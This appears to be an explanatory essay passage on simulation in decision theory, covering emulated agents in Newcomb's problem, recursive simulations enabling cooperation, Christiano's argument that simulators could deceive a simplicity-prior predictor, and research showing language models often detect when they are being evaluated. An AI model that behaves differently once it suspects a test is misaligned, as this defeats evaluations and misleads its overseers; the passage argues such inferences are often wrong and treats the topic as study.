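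Now suppose that before filling the closed box, the predictor runs a faithful emulation of the agent facing the same boxes. An agent looking at the boxes can't tell whether it is the emulation, whose choice determines what goes in the closed box, or the original, whose choice comes too late to change the contents.

Let q be the agent's probability that it is the emulation, and suppose that it wants the original to get as much money as possible. If it is the emulation, taking one box puts $1 million in the closed box. If it is the original, taking one box gives up $1,000. It should therefore take one box if

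q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,

which is true whenever q is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This calculation counts only what the choice causes, so causal decision theory now gives the same advice as evidential decision theory. With one emulation and one original, indifference would make q one half, but the agent needs only a tiny fraction of that.

The result depends on how the predictor works and on the agent's goals. A predictor that relied on a personality test would run no emulation, so q would be zero and the old disagreement would return. An emulation that wanted money only for itself would gain nothing by helping the original.

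In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga described a threat that would work on a selfish agent. Dr Evil is about to attack the Earth when he learns that someone has created an exact duplicate of him, in surroundings that look just like his own, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr Evil should consider himself as likely to be the duplicate as the original, which gives him a selfish reason to surrender. The threat wouldn't affect an agent that cared only about what happened outside the duplicate's surroundings.

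### Simulations as a way to cooperate

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, ask whether simulation could help two agents cooperate even if both care only about the real outcome. Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma. With the same payoffs as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

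Suppose the agents can first watch a simulation of themselves playing. This doesn't help them cooperate if the simulated agents can't watch a simulation too. Agents who have watched one know that they are real, so they defect.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let simulated pairs watch simulations of their own. Before each pair acts, a device runs another simulation with probability p and otherwise runs none, so the series almost certainly ends. The deepest pair acts first, having seen no simulation. The pair above watches them and then acts, and so on up to the real pair, whose actions alone determine the payoffs. Each pair can see how many simulations ran below it, but not whether a pair above is watching it.

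This has the same structure as a repeated game in which another round follows with probability p. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real choice to the last. In the usual repeated game, each round pays out, but players give less weight to later rounds because the game may have ended by then. Here only the last round pays. After rescaling, the two games give every pair of strategies the same expected payoffs, because the tth round, counting from zero, has weight

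pᵗ(1 − p)

in both of them.

Strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games therefore work here too. One is the grim trigger, which means cooperating unless the other agent has defected in a simulation below, and otherwise defecting. Suppose both agents follow it, and everyone has cooperated so far. If an agent keeps cooperating, the real pair eventually cooperates too, and it gets 3. If the agent defects, there are two possibilities. With probability 1 − p it is real and gets 5. With probability p it is simulated, the agents above see the defection, and the real pair ends up with 1 each. Cooperating is at least as good when

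3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + 1 × p.

This simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. When p is exactly 1/2, the device runs one simulation on average. If p is 0.99, defecting is worth 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating. If p is 0.4, defecting is worth 3.4, which makes it the better choice.

The calculation uses 1 − p as the agent's probability of being real. Kovarik and colleagues show that most indifference principles for assigning such probabilities agree in this case. Before an agent learns how many simulations ran below it, several of its copies are in the same position, and the principles can conflict. But by the time it chooses, it has seen the number, and only one pair in each run can have seen exactly that many simulations. Its probability of being n levels below reality is then pⁿ(1 − p), however many simulations it saw. The disagreement would return if each pair had to agree to run the next simulation, because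 the agents would then choose before seeing the number.

Cooperation is possible here but not guaranteed. If both agents always defect, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. One agent could also use a grim trigger to extort the other, for example by demanding to defect unpunished whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to agree to use the device only if both would gain.

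A fixed limit on the number of simulations causes more trouble. Suppose the device can run at most three. Agents who have seen three know that they are real, so they defect. Agents who have seen two know that any pair above them will defect whatever they do, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies to agents who have seen one simulation or none, and cooperation collapses as it does in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Cooperation can survive if the agents are uncertain about the limit.

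The simulated agents must also be unable to tell that they are simulated. Kovarik and colleagues describe an easy case in which Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does. Each gives a trusted third party a program that takes only a list of simulated donations as input and outputs an amount up to $100,000. Real and simulated runs of this program can look identical. If the programs had to make the donations through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. Contact with the outside world makes a simulation much harder to hide, as it does with the hypervisors that Garfinkel and colleagues studied.

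### Simulators inside a simplicity prior

Simulators might also influence an agent that has never been simulated, if it expects the world to be simple. In a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made this argument about predictors that, like AIXI, give short programs more weight than long ones.

Suppose such a predictor tries to forecast what a camera on Earth will record next. One program that fits the data contains the laws of our universe and instructions for finding the camera in it, which may be long because the camera is a small object in a large universe. Another program contains the laws of a different universe and a simple rule for reading output from some conspicuous place in it. If intelligent life evolves in that universe, its inhabitants might realise that predictors elsewhere give weight to this output. They could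 simulate those predictors, make the conspicuous place show what the camera records, and then show something false just before an important decision.

The second program needs no instructions for finding the camera, because the inhabitants look for important predictors themselves. The following invented numbers illustrate what the argument depends on.

| Part of the hypothesis | Honest program | Simulators' program |
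|---|---|---|
| Laws of the simulators' universe and rule for reading its output | None | 100 bits |
| Laws of our universe | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Finding the camera | 200 bits | 40 bits |
| Total | 600 bits | 540 bits |

The 440 bits in the last two rows before the total represent the 2⁻⁴⁴⁰ probability that the simulators pick our predictor, if they choose their target at random. This reduces the weight of their hypothesis as much as 440 extra bits would, though their program doesn't contain those bits. They need 40 bits to locate the camera because they consider only predictors that make important decisions, whereas the honest program has to locate one object among everything in the universe. In this example, their hypothesis has 2⁶⁰ times the weight of the honest one, so the predictor will mostly believe it.

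One reply is that nobody knows how long the programs actually are. Their lengths depend partly on the programming language, and in a language that made it easy to refer to cameras on Earth, the honest program would be shorter. Christiano's argument works only if the bits saved in finding the camera outnumber those needed to describe the simulators' own universe, and it is hard to see how anyone could check this.

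False predictions also reduce the simulators' weight. Each time they give only a 1% probability to what the camera then records, they lose a factor of 100, or about 6.6 bits, relative to a hypothesis that predicted it with certainty. With a lead of 60 bits, they can do this about nine times before the honest program overtakes them. This limits how long they can mislead the predictor, but one false prediction might be enough if the decision is important.

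Limits on computation offer more protection. The full prior is uncomputable, so the simulators can't work out exactly what a predictor using it will do, though an approximation might be good enough for them. A bounded predictor can't run either program in the example, because each would have to simulate a universe. It would probably use rough models of the camera's surroundings instead. Christiano's argument would apply to it only if its search for short programs found one that contained intelligent simulators and ran fast enough to use.

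A predictor could also adopt a policy of never acting on hypotheses like these. Simulators who understood the policy would have no reason to spend resources on influencing the predictor. But the predictor would have to recognise such hypotheses, which simulators design to look like ordinary ones until they matter.

### AI models and test environments

Kovarik and colleagues point out that people have long tested simple software agents in simulations that the agents can't tell from real use. Large language models can often tell the difference. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83% of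 the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. The models could do this because the tests' inputs differed from those in real use, so the tests were not faithful emulations of it.

If tests are rare, even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it flags one. Suppose some clue appears in 80% of tests and 10% of real conversations, and one conversation in 100 is a test. When the clue appears, the probability of a test is about 7%. A model that concluded from the clue that its actions had no real consequences would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

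A test can also have real consequences. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. A model that treated its surroundings as simulated in that situation could do real harm while following the apparent rules of an exercise.
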